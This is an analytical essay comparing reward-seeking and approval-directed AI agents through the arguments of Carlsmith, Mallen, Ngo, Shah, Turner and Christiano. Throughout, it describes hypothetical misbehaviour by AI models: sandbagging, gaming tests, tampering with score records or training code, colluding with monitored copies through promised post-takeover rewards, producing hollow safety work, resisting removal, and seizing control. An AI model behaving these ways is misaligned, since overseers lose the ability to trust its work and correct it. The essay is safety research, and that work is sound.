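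Carlsmith's remaining reason concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a task. He focuses on tasks that people can't do themselves but can check, such as finding a security flaw that is obvious once pointed out. Suppose developers want to know whether a model can hack into a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They can see whether the banana appears, so they can reward success. A reward seeker has no motive to hold back, provided the episode covers only this task, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose to hide what it can do.

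The advantage is smaller where people can't check the work. Carlsmith compares a reward seeker's output on such tasks to software written to impress a boss who knows nothing about computers. That software may be full of bugs, whereas a schemer's might embezzle the company's money. The boss could miss either problem, but the difference still matters a great deal. Carlsmith is less sure how often a schemer would take such risks. If it feared getting caught, it might put off all sabotage until it was confident of success, and until then it would look much like a reward seeker.

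### Noticing the problem and training it away

Alex Mallen, who wrote *Fitness-Seekers*, thinks developers would probably notice something wrong before a reward seeker became dangerous. Besides running honest tests, they can keep some of their best methods of checking work out of training, then use them to see whether the model cheats when it expects a weaker check. They can also experiment on earlier models, or on models they deliberately train to seek reward. A reward seeker may also give itself away. It has little reason to wait because the current episode is its only chance, and if it succeeds in seizing the score, it may not mind who finds out later.

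These checks wouldn't necessarily identify the motive, because a schemer that needs to cheat to survive training would fail some of them too. Mallen claims only that developers would probably see strong evidence of some kind of misalignment. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), he points to models that write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on data reserved for testing, or play down problems in their own work. He describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, and it doesn't show that any of these models seeks reward for its own sake.

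A reward seeker assigned to monitor another copy of itself might report that copy's attacks, because it cares only about its own score and covering for the other copy would put that score at risk for no gain. Mallen expects this to hold until attacks become too subtle for the developers to recognise even on careful inspection, because the monitor would then have no reason to expect a reward for reporting them. The monitored copy might also promise to reward the monitor after a takeover, which would take almost no resources.

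Responding to reward seeking is harder than noticing it. Developers want a model they can use, so they will be tempted to train until the warning signs stop. If they train on something close to the honest tests, the model may learn not to believe those tests. If they use up all their best checks in training, they lose their means of detecting any remaining cheating. The result could be a reward seeker that hides better, or a schemer.

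It could also be what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, a model whose main goal is to keep its influence over how the AI behaves. If an honest test offered this model a high score for bad behaviour, it would refuse, since accepting would lead the developers to remove it. Mallen says a reward seeker could naturally drift into this attitude. Scoring well and surviving have gone together throughout its training, and the honest test is the first time it has to choose between them.

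This is Cotra's argument about patience, except that in Mallen's version developers do see the problem, perhaps several times, and continue because the work is so valuable. They can use a model they know is misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors. Mallen doesn't think it would be exceptionally hard to avoid training against the warning signs without a race between companies. But a company that avoids it may keep detecting misalignment and still have no model it can safely use.

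### How a modest wish could still lead to loss of control

Mallen considers reward seekers and their relatives safer than schemers in many ways, but he does not think people could keep control of vastly superhuman ones. Some of the danger comes much earlier and does not require the models to rebel. A model that wants a high score puts its effort into whatever somebody might check. Research on AI safety is hard to check, whereas developers can measure progress in AI capabilities by running experiments. If companies give both kinds of research to such models, capabilities could advance rapidly while the models produce safety work that looks excellent but has little substance, which Mallen calls Potemkin work.

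The desire for reward may also not last. If developers stop scoring a model after its release, it can no longer clearly decide what to do by seeking reward, and it may start to reflect on what it wants. A single copy that settled on an ambitious, long-term goal could pass that goal to other copies through shared notes or memory files. A copy that cares only about its present score has much less reason to spread its own values, so the ambitious goal would tend to become more common. If small rewards are enough to satisfy a model, outsiders, including another AI that wants power, might also use them to bribe it.

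A reward seeker might also take over on its own. Mallen argues that a sufficiently capable model may find it safer to secure its score by force than to rely on unpredictable people, though he shares some of the common doubt that a model would conquer the world for one episode's score. Much depends on how much of its activity the model treats as one episode. If it is scored after building one training exercise, it will hardly have time to disempower anybody. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a far more plausible way to score well, and developers could encourage that view by continuing to train it on how the deployment turns out.

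Mallen also suspects that by the time AI systems can take over, developers or their AI assistants may be shaping new models' motives directly, in which case those models might not be reward seekers. The argument for eventual takeover is therefore only about what a very capable reward seeker would do if one exists.

### Giving the model what it wants

If a model mainly wants a high score, developers could give it one. Mallen proposes that developers satisfy wants that are easy to satisfy, as long as they do not catch the model undermining their control. He compares these wants to hunger, which is not a moral virtue but is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat.

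In one version, developers first offer the model choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, to find out how much reward is enough. They then promise it nearly the maximum score for every task, with a small bonus for doing the task well and nothing if they catch it engaging in subversion. In the invented example above, Cotra's Alex averaged a score of 0.8 under human control and had reason to rebel once its chance of success passed 80 per cent. With a guaranteed 0.99, that threshold rises to 99 per cent. If the model only wants somebody to record a high score, the promise costs almost nothing to keep. If it wants the training program to compute an actual weight update, the developers would have to run that computation for every output. Mallen estimates that this would raise the cost of running the model by about 70 per cent, even if they never used the updated weights.

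The proposal might also improve the model's work. If a model mostly wants to help but has picked up a habit of chasing scores, guaranteeing its score lets it focus on the quality of its safety research instead of how the research will look to a grader.

But the threshold falls if the model doubts that the developers will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that they will, it values the guaranteed 0.99 at about 0.69, which makes rebellion more attractive than it was at 0.8. Developers also have to find out what the model wants, and it may not tell them. When Mallen tried a simple version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose.

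A satisfied model might also become lazy, although extra training could perhaps correct this. The model's other motives are a more serious problem. If nine tenths of its motivation is a wish for reward and one tenth is a wish for long-term power, satisfying the wish for reward leaves the wish for power to drive its behavior, restrained mainly by the model's fear of losing the reward. Mallen thinks developers should probably not satisfy such a model. He also does not expect reward to restrain an AI that is confident it can take control, so satisfying models could give developers more time but could not replace giving the models better motives.

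Mallen and Anders Woodruff have nonetheless proposed deliberately giving models a desire for reward. Training often rewards cheating by accident, and they would like the model to attribute its cheating to a limited motive that developers can satisfy later, which they call a spillway motivation. Ideally, the model would believe what developers tell it about its rewards, keep this motivation after reflecting on it, and ignore offers from anyone else. Mallen acknowledges that the plan could make cheating more common, or give the model a more coherent desire for reward that it could pursue in new ways, including by undermining human control.

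## The view that approval and reward are interchangeable training signals

Whether training on ratings produces an approval-directed agent or a reward seeker may depend on how training uses the ratings. In most proposals for building approval-directed agents, someone scores each action when the agent takes it, and only that score, not any later reward, strengthens or weakens the action. Researchers call this myopic training.

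In July 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes capable agents much harder to train and has no clear safety benefit. His central point was that for any set of approval scores, there is a set of ordinary rewards that favours exactly the same behaviour. Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Abram Demski all replied, and Ngo revised parts of his essay in response.

### What approval asks of the rater

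In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward can strengthen actions that came long before it. A program that wins a game of Go gets its reward at the end, and training passes some of the credit back to the moves that led to the win. The discount factor, γ, controls how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so later rewards don't count.

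The score for an action must therefore include an estimate of the action's consequences. Ngo writes M(s,a) for the score of action a in situation s, and calls M the approval function. He counts the agent's thoughts during a step as part of its action, so a rater can also mark down bad reasoning.

Ngo first objects that rating actions demands too much of the rater. A simple program could supply the reward for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, because it only had to recognise a win. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had first needed to understand the merits of each move. To rate actions, a person has to know in advance what works, instead of leaving the agent to discover it as they could when rating results. They may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

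Suppose an agent sends an email and the rater can't tell whether it was good. In ordinary training, the rater can give it 0 for now and a high or low reward when the reply arrives, and training will pass the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the rater has to score the email at once. Ngo makes the same point about speeches, which are easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and about ideas for companies, which are easier to judge after somebody has tried them.

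Ngo accepts that waiting for results doesn't help with plans that take decades. Shah gives this point more weight, arguing that someone has to predict which actions will turn out well because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. If the agent makes the prediction, people have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and nobody really knows how to ensure that. Shah would therefore have people make the prediction, perhaps with the agent's help, and accept the drawbacks.

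Ngo also points out that developers can let the whole run finish, show the rater what happened, and then ask for a separate score for each action. He calls this semi-myopia. Training still adjusts each action by its own score alone, but the score now reflects actual results.

Semi-myopia makes the rater's job easier but brings back a danger that myopic training was supposed to remove. Suppose ten actions together mislead the rater into thinking the final result is superb. The rater sees the whole run and gives all ten high scores, so training strengthens all ten, much as it would if the last action had earned a large ordinary reward. Shah agrees that anyone worried about manipulation over ten actions shouldn't let the run go on for ten actions before rating it. He doesn't think this defeats the case for approval, because rewards also go wrong in many ways that don't involve manipulation.

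### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's mathematical argument uses a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If a delivery robot earns 2 points for dropping off a parcel on the way to a junction, and the best route from there earns another 6, going to the junction has a value of 8, although its immediate reward is only 2.

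The optimal value function, usually written Q, gives this number for every action in every situation. If action a in situation s leads to a new situation s', then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + γ max over a' of Q(s',a')

Here R is the immediate reward, and the last term is the discounted value of the best action available in the new situation. An agent that knows Q only needs to take the action with the highest value.

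Now suppose that developers have approval scores instead of rewards. They can put M in place of Q and solve the equation for R:

R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) − γ max over a' of M(s',a')

The reward for an action is its approval score minus the discounted score of the best action available next. If the rater gives an action 8, the best next action would score 6, and the discount factor γ is 1, then the reward is 2. An agent in ordinary training would value the action at 2 + 6 = 8, the same as the rater's score. This holds for every action in every situation, so the agent ranks its options as the rater does.

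The following run of three actions uses the same numbers. The agent takes the action with the highest approval at each step.

| Step | Approval for the action taken | Best approval available next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The rewards add up to 8. Suppose that at the second step the agent instead takes an action that the rater scores at 4 and leads to the same place. Its reward for that step falls from 1 to −1, and its total falls to 6, a loss of exactly the 2 points of approval it gave up. The agent therefore earns the highest total by taking the most approved action every time.

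An agent trained to maximise the sum of its approval scores would have a reason to steer towards situations in which the rater is generous. Ngo's formula removes that reason, because an action that leads to higher scores later gets a correspondingly lower reward now. Approval is therefore equivalent to one carefully constructed reward, but not to every reward that developers might build from the same ratings.

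The conversion also works in the other direction. Developers can start with an ordinary reward, work out the optimal value function, and use those values as approval scores. If planning how to reach highly rewarded situations helps an agent in ordinary training, it also helps one in myopic training, which needs to know which actions the rater will score highly. For example, a chess player who earns a point only for winning has to look ahead, and so does one who is scored after each move on an accurate estimate of the chance of winning.

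The argument therefore shows that an agent may be able to learn to make long-term plans even if training never rewards it for later results. But it establishes only that the two kinds of training have the same best behaviour, not that they are equally likely to reach it or that the models they produce would have the same goals.

Shah accepts the equivalence, at least when there are few possible actions, but sees no reason to use it. Approval scores already show which actions deserve credit, and converting them into rewards discards this information, so the agent has to recover it. Ngo agrees that conversion alone would make training harder. He wants ordinary training because a rater who discovers that an earlier score was wrong can correct it by adding a later reward.

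The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires the highest approval available in the next situation, and nobody can check every possible action if the agent is steering a car or writing an essay. Ngo expects that people who could produce approval scores that account for all the relevant effects could also find a very nearly equivalent reward. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about engineering that doesn't follow from the proof.

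### Tampering and rewards for outcomes

Ngo says his result holds only if the agent cannot influence the training setup. Suppose an agent could spend three steps gaining access to the training computer, losing 1 point on each, and then add 10 points to its recorded score. With γ at 1, ordinary training would credit the whole sequence with a gain of 7 and reinforce every step. Myopic training would credit each of the three preparatory steps only with its own 1-point loss. The agent might still learn to tamper when it had an immediate opportunity, but it wouldn't learn to seek one out.

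Ngo doubts that this difference would matter much in practice. Even basic precautions would make the training code hard to reach, so an agent trying things at random is very unlikely to change it by accident. An agent that does change it will have done so intentionally, and would also have to stop people from shutting it down. Ngo concludes that developers need to prevent that intention from forming, and that myopic training doesn't obviously help with this.

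Ngo considers whether an agent might form the intention just by learning how its training works. For comparison, after people learned about evolution, some began to argue that behaviour was good because it increased reproductive fitness. Ngo expects such effects to be small in AI, because an agent intelligent enough to understand its training will already have most of its goals. He calls this line of thought very speculative.

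Ngo's argument about accidents applies better to agents that start with no knowledge than to language models, which know a lot about software before reinforcement learning begins. Mallen's examples of models that write the expected test answers into their code suggest that models can find flaws in scoring without any settled wish for reward. Rewriting the training program would be much harder. But if early success at gaming a score can encourage more ambitious attempts, the kind of training could affect whether models form the intention that Ngo wants to prevent.

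Turner, who later wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, added that the conversion doesn't always work if rewards can depend only on outcomes. Suppose an honest action and a dishonest one lead to the same situation, in which the best next action would score 6. The rater gives the honest action 8 and the dishonest one 3. With γ at 1, Ngo's formula gives them rewards of 2 and −3. A reward that depends only on the resulting situation would be the same for both actions, so it can't reproduce the rater's preference for honesty.

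People who worry about reward are usually thinking of rewards for outcomes, such as a score for berries collected or games won, which doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The reward in Ngo's equivalence can depend on the agent's methods, because it includes the rater's opinion of each action.

Turner also thinks the equivalence is not enough to show that approval is dangerous, because the same argument would apply to agents that don't seek power. For example, an approval function could give each action a random score between 0 and 1, and an agent could always take the action with the highest score. Ngo's formula can describe this agent as maximising some reward. If maximising a reward were enough to make an agent seek power, this agent would probably do so, but it acts at random.

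The theory behind the comment concerns optimal behaviour for different rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved that certain symmetries in an agent's environment are enough to make optimal behaviour tend towards seeking power. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the result applies to most reward functions when the agent can observe its whole environment, and the agent seeks power by staying alive and keeping its options open.

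Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If we give each of the four outcomes a random reward, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice three times out of four. If we instead give random approval scores to the two actions, switching off scores higher half the time, so scoring actions at random doesn't inherently favor keeping options open.

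The later work extends the theory to many kinds of decision-maker that don't act optimally, so the worry about rewards applies to them too. But neither result shows what a real person's approval would favour, because no rater gives scores at random. Turner concludes that any argument about approval has to use specific facts about how people decide what to approve of. Ngo could agree, since his next argument is about how a useful rater would have to think.

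### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Suppose developers train a model to write bestselling novels. They let it write only one paragraph at a time and score each paragraph separately, because they assume it can't manipulate a reader within a single paragraph. The model plans a sequence of paragraphs that would make a good novel but also contain a lot of pro-AI propaganda.

The rater reads the first paragraph. To judge how much it contributes to a bestseller, she has to predict how the book will continue. If her prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, which she finds persuasive. She therefore gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score, so training rewards the model for manipulation it has not yet carried out and strengthens its habit of planning to manipulate her.

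She might try to avoid this by predicting only that propaganda is coming, without working out what it says. Ngo replies that the propaganda might help the book sell, so she would have to analyse it to find out whether it does. She also can't recognise in advance which passages will manipulate her. If she could, she could mark them down and wouldn't need to restrict the model to one paragraph.

Ngo thinks a rater's predictions are unlikely to be good enough to judge useful plans but too vague to reproduce the words that would sway her, because engineering usually depends on small details even more than persuasion does. If a model is building a rocket in a simulation, a rater who scores individual actions has to recognize why particular nuts and bolts matter months before the rocket needs them. A rater who can't predict in that much detail is safer from manipulation, but she also can't train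 the model to build the rocket.

This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on the rater's foresight, though I is weaker than the mathematical result.

The view assumes that a rater who predicts a persuasive passage will be persuaded by it, even though she reads it as a forecast of what an AI system might write. People who study propaganda sometimes fall for it, but not always. A rater might also use general knowledge of rockets to understand why a bolt will matter, without predicting everything the model will do next.

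Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested instead that developers could train a model to imitate what a person with AI help would do, and score it only by how closely it matched. Nobody would then judge the model's actions by their consequences, so a manipulative plan would get no reward unless the person would have acted the same way. Ngo called this reasonable, but he doesn't expect such imitation to keep up with other ways of training AI.

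### Small errors in reward and in approval

Shah defends myopic training mainly by arguing that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring result, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. His claim is about which behaviour scores best and doesn't address what a trained model would want. Most simple rewards give an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Approval does so only if the rater thinks those actions are good.

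One of Shah's examples is an experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring its actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah admits that a person handing out rewards would probably have stopped it too, so his claim is that people are better at giving approval than rewards, partly because they aren't used to thinking in terms of rewards.

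Ngo answers that this works for tasks where people already know what they want the agent to do. Very capable agents would be valuable because they could find strategies nobody had thought of, and people would find it much easier to reward the results of those strategies than to score the steps.

Ngo also considers a rater who approves of actions according to how many berries she expects them to lead to. An agent given a simple reward for collecting berries has reasons to gain power, and if the rater's forecasts are right, an agent trained on her approval has the same reasons. Shah replies that she would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo responds that a reward can also penalise seizing power, if the rater is equally able to notice it. He thinks it is no advantage that most approval functions are safe if none of the safe ones produce the behaviour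 people want.

Turner thinks the two cases are less alike than this. He compares an agent that maximises a reward for his having a fun day with one that takes the actions he most approves of as steps towards a fun adventure. He expects the first agent to take over the world without giving him much fun. The second would take over only if many separate judgements about single actions all favoured steps in the same dangerous plan. He thinks maximising approval might lead to short-term manipulation, but he is not convinced that it would lead to long-term power-seeking.

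Ngo argues that the judgements are not separate, because the rater bases all of them on the same kind of forecast. If she believes that more power would help produce a fun adventure, she will approve of every step towards gaining power. Turner said the probable crux of their disagreement was whether a reward could penalise power-seeking equally well, but did not pursue the question further in that exchange.

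Demski helps explain when Shah's claim is true by asking how the errors arise. A rater's independent mistakes about different actions are unlikely to add up to a coherent and dangerous plan, but errors across many ratings might if they all come from a single wrong conclusion about what people value. Ngo makes the related point that a small error in the process that produces approval can affect many scores.

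GPT-4o's flattery, which users' clicks probably encouraged, is an example of a shared error because it affected many different conversations. It supports Ngo's account of how errors can add up, but it is not evidence that they add up to an attempt to take control. Experiments that train agents on both kinds of signal address that question more directly.

### Forecasts and habits

Ngo, Shah and Demski agree that myopic training does not guarantee myopic motivation. A model with myopic motivation doesn't choose its actions for the sake of later rewards. A myopically trained model may still learn to plan far ahead because planning helps it earn approval now, and it may come to care about the results. Turner acknowledged that he had been thinking about myopic motivation while Ngo was discussing myopic training. Ngo also thinks ordinary training could produce approval-directed agents at least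 as well as myopic training. Hubinger values myopic motivation as a protection against scheming, and he finds it quite plausible that ordinary training could produce it.

They still disagree about whether people can approve of actions without forecasting the results. Ngo thinks that people naturally judge actions by their outcomes. A rater who wanted to train a capable agent would predict where an action would lead and decide how good that would be. She would in effect be estimating a reward, and would do better to wait and see what happened.

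Shah says this doesn't match his experience. He thinks people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they meet something new. Most people reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and he doubts they usually reach that judgment by comparing the outcomes. A rater with habits like these could give a low rating to a step towards seizing power even if she expected it to produce more berries.

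Ngo allows that a rater might judge some thoughts directly, for example by asking whether the agent is planning to manipulate someone. Even then, later evidence would help, because if the agent changes its plan when the rater starts to pay closer attention, the original plan was probably manipulative. Forbidding bad thoughts would also not be enough to make an agent good at its work. Ngo therefore prefers to add some myopic supervision to training that mostly rewards results.

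He challenged Shah to explain how people could train an agent to superhuman skill at a game like Go without scoring outcomes. Shah answered that the overseer could be made stronger than the agent with help from other AI systems. He concedes that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, and that myopic training would then have little or no advantage in getting the agent to behave well in situations the overseer couldn't judge.

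## Do the two agents want the same thing?

Ngo's formula shows that approval scores and rewards can favour exactly the same behaviour in training. Two agents that behave alike there may still want different things, and the difference will show if they get a chance to edit their scores. "A high rating" could mean the number in a database or the overseer's careful opinion. It could be the rating somebody actually gives or the one they would give if asked, it could follow today's standards or next year's, and it could cover one action or many. Each meaning gives an agent different reasons to interfere with whoever rates it.

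### The recorded rating or the considered opinion

A reward-on-the-episode seeker usually wants a score that some part of the reward process actually produces. An approval-directed agent follows the rating its overseer would give after long thought, though the overseer may never give it. Carlsmith calls a target "concrete" if it is the output of a physical process, and "platonic" if it is the output of something more abstract, such as the opinion of a hypothetical panel of evaluators.

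Suppose a coding agent finds a bug that lets it overwrite the number the training program uses to update the agent's weights. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model that wants that number to be high would use the bug, even if its code fails the tests and the score in the logs stays low. A model that wants a high score in the logs would have a reason to edit the logs instead. An approval-directed agent has no reason to do either, because an overseer who thought carefully about these actions would rate both badly.

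Carlsmith expects reward seekers to behave very differently depending on which part of the process they care about. Ngo gave examples in an exchange with Christiano about Cotra's takeover scenario. Some training methods use an extra network, called a critic, to estimate how well the model is doing. A model that wanted to impress its critic might rewrite the critic to always give a high estimate, and stop. A model that wanted the largest possible share of the available reward might change the training program so that only one step counted, get a perfect score on it, and stop.

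Ngo didn't think any of these cases was particularly likely. He wanted to show that getting reward by doing tasks and getting it by seizing the training system are quite different, so a model that learns to do one won't necessarily do the other. Christiano replied that in every case the model still grabs power and does something bad, even if it doesn't want to keep that power. If developers then trained it to stop taking over the data centre, they would end up with a model that takes power and keeps it.

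A hypothetical target removes the clearest reason to interfere, since nobody can hack or threaten a panel that doesn't exist. Carlsmith still worries that caring about a hypothetical rating would give a model reasons to seek power, as many other goals do. He doesn't say how, but one possible case is a model that wants to perform as many actions as possible that the panel would rate highly. It could perform more of them, without changing the panel's opinion of any action, by running for longer, making copies of itself and stopping people from switching it off.

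Arthur, the agent in Christiano's original essay, lacks this motive because it isn't trying to build up a total. It makes copies of itself only if Hugh, its overseer, would rate that above the alternatives.

Arthur could also come to seek power because it has to predict Hugh's ratings, and an agent that wanted better predictions could want more computers. Christiano again answers by applying the approval rule to Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur performs a calculation only because Hugh would approve of it.

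The version of Arthur that learns from examples has an actual target rather than a hypothetical one, because it goes by whatever Hugh later enters. False entries could therefore change what it aims at. Even a version that goes by what Hugh would think after a few hours may have a reason to write a false summary, if the summary would still convince him by then.

### Whether anybody gives the rating

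Developers may train on only some of a model's episodes. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that wants the reward its episode will actually get from one that wants to do whatever would earn a high reward if developers selected the episode for training. Only the first aim gives a model a reason to influence which episodes developers select.

Suppose developers select one episode in ten. A model can work normally, which scores 8 if the episode is selected, or add something alarming, which guarantees selection but lowers the score to 5. If an unselected episode counts as 0, working normally has an expected reward of 0.8 and adding something alarming earns 5, so a model that wants actual reward adds something alarming. A model that assumes the episode will be selected compares 8 with 5 and works normally.

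Ngo thought this made reward a strange thing for a model to want. Whenever developers ran such a model without intending to reward it, it would mainly try to convince them to add the episode to the training data, and they would probably notice. Whether the model wanted to be selected for training would also depend on where the reward scale started. If it expected a score of −3 when selected and 0 otherwise, it would try not to be selected.

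Christiano replied that training discourages this behaviour. Only selected episodes affect the weights, and among those the alarming output scores 5 while normal work scores 8. The updates therefore push the model away from raising the alarm. He expected a reward-seeking model to maximise its reward on the assumption that the episode would be part of training.

Ngo answered that the model's own behaviour can determine whether its episode is used in training. Suppose developers credibly tell a model that they will use its data only if it misbehaves badly. A model that maximises reward on the assumption that its episode will be selected would then seem to need to misbehave just enough to make that assumption true. Christiano thought that training would remove this habit too, because the misbehaviour would get a low reward, and that the model would learn to ignore how its actions affect selection.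 He agreed that the model's behaviour would be hard to sum up in an English sentence, but was confident that it would learn not to give up reward for a better chance of selection.

Christiano's argument is convincing for tricks that a model tries during training. It is less convincing for tricks that a model first thinks of after release, since no update will have penalised them. Carlsmith rightly claims only that a desire for actual reward is less likely insofar as training penalises the behaviour it leads to.

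Another participant in the exchange asked what "reward" would mean if a model copied itself to an outside server and the original laboratory then blew up. Christiano accepted that the word is ambiguous in some situations, and that a model might deliberately steer towards them. He thought that in ordinary use it clearly means the reward the model would have got if the random draw had picked that episode. Redwood Research also finds it ambiguous how reward seekers would behave after release, but considers it quite plausible that they would act as though still in training.

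Christiano's approval-directed agents are designed to have the conditional aim. Arthur predicts what Hugh will say if Hugh says anything, and in the version with two learners, both choose as though someone were going to score them. If Christiano is right about training, reward seekers will also tend to choose as though they were going to be scored. Whether anyone actually gives a rating therefore does little to distinguish the two agents.

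A model's assumption that someone will score its episode also does little to prevent tampering. The model doesn't try to influence whether the scoring happens, but it still aims for a high score. If it can make the record read 10 whatever the rater thinks, it has a reason to do so.

The rating someone would give if asked is not always a considered one. A rater might give a program a 9 after looking at it for 10 seconds, but a 4 after spending an afternoon with it. A reward seeker that expects a quick check will aim for the 9, even if the check never happens, while an approval-directed agent chooses its actions based on the more considered rating of 4.

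### Today's rater or next year's

Developers change the reward process when they replace raters, retrain reward models or rewrite checklists. Carlsmith imagines a model trained in 2023 that still wants, in 2024, to behave in ways that would score well under the 2023 process. He calls this a fixed reward process. If a model instead wants a high score from whatever process developers will actually use, the process is changeable, and the model has a reason to predict changes and perhaps to cause them.

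Suppose a strict engineer would rate a piece of code 6, while a lenient checking program would rate it 9. A model that maximizes whichever rating is issued gains 3 points if it can get the program to replace the engineer before the code is rated, but a model that aims only to meet the engineer's standards gains nothing from the replacement.

A fixed target also gives outsiders less reason to interfere, because they can't steer the model by taking control of the rating. This would matter a great deal in a speculative case described by Redwood Research, in which a model that cared about reward arriving much later might expect future AI systems to take over and reward it retroactively for helping them. The model would then behave much like a schemer.

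Carlsmith nonetheless thinks models are less likely to learn fixed targets. If the 2024 process differs from the 2023 one, a model that keeps aiming at the old standard will lose reward, and training will change it. This pressure exists only during training and only where the two standards differ, so a model that developers no longer update could keep following an old standard indefinitely.

An approval-directed agent's target can change too, since Hugh can approve of a better overseer replacing him, but Arthur judges the handover by Hugh's standards. If Hugh would rate the handover a 2, Arthur has no reason to want it, even if the new overseer would rate everything Arthur does a 9.

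The handover is still a weak point. A reader of the essay's 2018 republication objected that a manipulator might persuade Hugh to give up his role, which seemed much more likely than a manipulator influencing every one of Hugh's decisions. The reader suggested that Arthur should refuse to change its overseer unless an outside observer agreed. That would make manipulation harder, since the manipulator would have to fool more people, but not impossible.

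A model might also resist changes to its own aims. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from researchers who measured reward-seeking in 2026, distinguishes between reasons for wanting reward. The case for expecting a model to be harder to correct through training is strongest when it pleases its overseers now to accomplish something else later. A model that wants a high score for its own sake, and only on the current episode, has much less to protect from later training.

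### One action or the whole episode

An approval-directed agent chooses each action based only on the rating for that action. A reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about the total reward it gets over the episode, so it may accept a low rating now to get higher ratings later.

Redwood Research points out that a single transcript can contain more than one episode. Suppose developers give a model one reward for writing a program and a separate reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated. The programming and the report are then separate episodes, so a reward seeker could cheat to raise its first score and then confess to raise its second. Work from several transcripts can also belong to one episode if developers score the combined result.

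Hugh can consider the distant future when he rates an action, but Arthur has no reason of its own to seek out situations in which Hugh will rate it generously. A reward seeker does have such a reason, as long as the generous ratings arrive within its episode. It might use one step to make the next nine easier to score well on, even if that step achieves nothing else. Arthur would take such a step only if Hugh preferred it to the alternatives.

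### A coding agent's first step

An invented example shows how these differences affect a single choice. A coding agent works in two steps, first writing tests and then writing a program that should pass them. The rater scores each step, and the two scores together make up the episode's reward.

Thorough tests expose faults in the program, so the agent gets 8 for the tests but only 6 for the program. Trivial tests are less useful and get 6, but the program passes all of them and gets 10. The agent could also change both entries in the score record to 10, an action its overseer would rate 0. Or it could write poor tests with a misleading summary that would convince even a careful overseer they were excellent. The summary gets 9, but the program then disappoints everyone and gets 4.

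| First step | Considered approval | Recorded rating | Later rating | Episode total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 8 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Write trivial tests | 6 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Alter the score record | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Write a misleading summary | 9 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The reward-on-the-episode seeker alters the record, for a total of 20 points. If developers protect the record, it writes trivial tests, for a total of 16. It has little reason to write the misleading summary, which earns one point more than thorough tests at the first step but loses two at the second.

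A model that seeks only a high recorded rating for its current step also alters the record, because 10 is the highest number in that column. A return-on-the-action seeker behaves this way when training credits each action with only its own rating. If developers protect the record, this model writes the misleading summary to get a rating of 9, regardless of the later score of 4.

The approval-directed agent writes the misleading summary, since its overseer would give that a 9. If the overseer could see through the summary, the agent would instead write thorough tests, which the overseer would give an 8. The agent leaves the record alone even when nobody is protecting it.

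Protecting the record therefore changes what both reward seekers do, but neither of them then writes thorough tests. An overseer who is harder to fool gets thorough tests from the approval-directed agent, but not from the episode seeker, which never wanted to write the summary. To get thorough tests from the episode seeker, developers would have to protect the record and also lower the second-step rating for trivial tests. With these numbers, that rating would have to be below 8, so that the total for trivial tests falls below 14.

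### When the choices coincide

The gap between what the two agents maximise has three parts. For each action *a*, let A(a) be the overseer's considered approval, J(a) the rater's actual opinion, R(a) the recorded rating, and L(a) the sum of the later ratings in the same episode. The reward-on-the-episode seeker maximises the expected value of R(a) + L(a), which we can write as

R(a) + L(a) = A(a) + [J(a) − A(a)] + [R(a) − J(a)] + L(a)

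The approval-directed agent maximises only the expected value of A(a). The first bracket is the difference between the rater's opinion and the overseer's considered opinion, and the second is the amount that tampering adds to the record. If the rater and the overseer both think that altering the record deserves 0, altering it gives 0 + 0 + 10 + 10, the total of 20 in the table.

Each of the three extra terms disappears under one condition. If an episode contains only one action, there are no later ratings, so L(a) is 0. If the agent can't tamper, the record matches the rater's opinion. If the rater judges every action as the overseer would after long thought, the rater's opinion matches considered approval. If all three conditions hold, only A(a) is left, so the two agents rank their options the same way, provided they make the same predictions.

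In the example, these conditions remove the later ratings and the option of altering the record. Considered approval and the recorded rating are then equal for every remaining action, so both agents write the misleading summary, which gets a rating of 9. Both agents share the rater's errors as well as good judgement. In such a setting, an approval-directed agent offers no extra protection against misleading work.

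The agents can also agree under weaker conditions. A rater who adds one point to every score changes neither agent's ranking. Small differences between actions in the later ratings may not matter either. The overseer prefers thorough tests to trivial ones by 2 points, and the episode seeker disagrees only because trivial tests earn 4 points more in the later ratings. If trivial tests earned only 1 point more there, both agents would prefer thorough tests.

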